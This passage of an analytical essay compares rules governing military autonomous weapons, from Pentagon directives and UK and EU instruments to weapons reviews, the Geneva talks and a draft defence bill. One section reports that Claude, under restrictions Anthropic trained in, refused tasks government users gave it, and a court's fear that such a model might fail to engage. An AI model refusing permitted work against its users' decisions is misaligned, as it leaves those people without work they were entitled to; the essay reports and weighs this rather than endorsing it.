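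Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough to analyse the risks, and he was mainly concerned about American troops. He asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing them by mistake. He also warned that an accident abroad could lead a host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke such an accident. These are good reasons for an army to want strict rules even if it cares little about ethics.

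Hegseth has meanwhile been speeding up reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September, he gave lawyers 10 days to review counter-drone weapons once they had the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo also barred the services from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. He issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

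Much of this is sensible. Soldiers on a base under drone attack can die while they wait for paperwork, and repeating the same test for each service wastes time. The department also says the memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for one who approves it, so a busy official with mild doubts will probably approve.

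The Pentagon is also setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin work by October 2027. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials in charge wrote in November that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

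### Britain and the European Union

Britain's main instrument is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence rulebook from November 2024 on making military AI dependable. It turns five ethical principles into duties for project teams and requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. It is more detailed than the Pentagon's tenets and harder for a team to ignore. But it is an internal publication, so a minister who wanted to allow attacks without human involvement could have the ministry rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. The families of people killed by a British drone also could not sue simply because a team had skipped a required step.

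The European Union has a rule closer to a prohibition, but it restricts only EU funding. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund bars the EU from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. No general or defence minister can waive this rule, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change the law to remove it.

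The wording is open to interpretation, however. A munition with a data link that the operator can switch off arguably offers the *possibility* of control. Its makers could also say that it strikes trucks and not humans, even though a strike could kill the truck's crew. The regulation separately allows funding for defensive countermeasures. A government can also develop an excluded weapon with its own money, or add the forbidden function in a later update that the EU does not fund.

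### Weapons reviews

The weapons review is a treaty obligation for states that have joined Additional Protocol I, and no official can waive it on the grounds that a war is urgent. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules, including when it modifies an autonomous weapon.

The weakness is that each state reviews its own weapons. No international inspector checks the result, and the treaty does not require states to publish it. A state that skips the review violates international law, but the weapon stays in service unless someone in that country objects.

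A review could still protect the munition's safeguards if the lawyers approved the weapon only on certain conditions, such as a 30-minute limit on each search and an operator's approval before each dive. The commander who wanted six hours would then need a new review, and an officer who ignored the limit would be using the weapon in a way no lawyer had approved.

Monthly updates make this harder, because twelve full reviews a year would soon become a formality. The lawyers could instead approve the recogniser on the condition that each new version mislabels no more than a fixed number of civilian trucks in a realistic set of images. The full review would reopen if a version failed this test or if the air force added a new kind of target. Ethics by design would be useful here because it can produce such a test. The ten-day limit for counter-drone weapons might also allow enough time to check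 a result against an existing standard, but hardly enough to develop one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Unlike lawyers and campaigners, a supplier can build a restriction into the product. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted Claude for all lawful uses. In March 2026, after months of negotiations, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

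The courts have split over the two designations of Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, so the Pentagon can still bar Claude from its systems and its contractors' defence work.

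In upholding the designation, the majority relied partly on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had then refused tasks that government users gave it. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an operation overseas. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to engage, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to guard against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

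The majority's fear is reasonable. If a ship's missile defence relied on a model that mistook a legitimate engagement for a forbidden one, the crew could die. But any restriction that can stop a wrongful attack can also stop a rightful one by mistake. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic largely because its restriction worked, whereas it could have ignored one that existed only on paper.

Trump's June memorandum applies the same reasoning to every supplier. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a fielded AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. There is a good case for the first rule, because a company could otherwise switch off an army's equipment during a battle. Contracts are likely to turn the policy into requirements for suppliers,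 according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

The memorandum is also stricter about exceptions than Directive 3000.09. An agency that wants to keep working with an offending supplier can get a waiver for a year at most, and the agency's head must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The directive puts neither limit on the waiver that lets an autonomous weapon skip its senior reviews.

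A supplier's restriction has other weaknesses. The company can drop it, perhaps after a change of management or poor financial results. If a competitor accepts any lawful use, the Pentagon can switch, losing some time and perhaps some quality but still getting the function it wanted. The restriction also covers only what the company thought to exclude. Claude was part of Maven when Maven was suggesting targets in Iran. Since officers approved those strikes, Anthropic's objection to *fully* autonomous weapons probably would not have covered the strike on the school.

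### The Geneva conference

A treaty could bind buyers and suppliers in many countries. About 100 states wanted the November 2026 conference in Geneva to open negotiations on one. But the conference is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block what the majority wants. The United States and Russia have both long resisted new binding rules. The members settled for a mandate to continue work for another two years, so talks could run until late 2028 without treaty negotiations starting.

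The mandate places no limit on any weapon. States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s. The largest military powers mostly stayed out of those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. Such a treaty could still affect arms makers in countries that joined.

### Who could remove the safeguards

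The instruments differ most in who can set them aside:

| Instrument | Who can set it aside | Does a software update reopen it? | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles and tenets | The Pentagon | The tenets encourage monitoring | Auditors may criticise the project |
| Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews; the Pentagon can rewrite the rest | Yes, if the change is substantial | No penalty in the text |
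| US targeting doctrine | Commanders in exceptional cases; the Pentagon can revise it | No, it governs procedure | Discipline by superiors, at most |
| JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | Teams assess risks through the system's life | Internal action |
| European Defence Fund exclusion | Only EU lawmakers | Only within funded work | The developer can lose its funding |
| Weapons review | No official, if the state has joined the treaty | Yes, if it amounts to a new weapon | The state is responsible, but nobody inspects |
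| Supplier's restriction | The supplier | A new model can tighten or drop it | The supplier can refuse; the customer can replace it |
| Geneva mandate | Nothing to set aside yet | No | None |

A commander who wanted an American munition to search for six hours would have the best chance with a waiver from the deputy secretary. The rules that are hardest to waive would do little to prevent this, because the EU's rule applies only to EU funding and the treaty duty to review weapons does not bind the United States.

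### Flexible policy and binding law

There is a serious case for keeping the rules flexible. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and did not replace it until 2023, and the directive's definitions still fit poorly with software that chooses targets for people to approve. A yearly review could correct this within months, but the gap would be harder to close if Congress had made the 2023 text law. Soldiers also discover problems that legislators did not foresee. For example, if the enemy jams every data link, a rule that each munition must wait for an operator's approval could leave aircrew exposed to nearby air defences.

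Flexibility can also loosen constraints, though, and in 2026 the Pentagon used it mostly to speed things up. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from a group that lobbies for AI regulation, objects that the directive does not define "human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress. The group wants a law requiring meaningful human oversight of any AI-enabled system involved in lethal force.

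In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the yearly defence bill that would put the directive's review process into law. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to collect data on failures and near misses, which might finally show how often human checks work. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

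Small Wars Journal (2026) overstates the provision when it describes it as blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". The draft keeps the flexible phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. One officer watching fifty munitions could also count as supervision. Still, the requirement to provide a way to intervene would be hard to meet for a munition that flies for six hours without a data link.

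The House committee's version leaves much more to the Pentagon. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed the bill, and its future was uncertain after the midterm elections, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The two sides could agree on some points. Technical thresholds, such as the recogniser's permitted error rate, belong in policy because they will have to change with the technology. Congress could set by law who must approve a weapon, what records it keeps and whom the Pentagon must tell about a waiver. These questions have little to do with the latest software, and settling them would not require Congress to specify how weapons are built.

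Countries can leave even a treaty. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. But they had to give public notice and wait six months, and a country that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. The deputy secretary of defense, by contrast, could waive the senior reviews of the munition during a war, on the same day that somebody asked.
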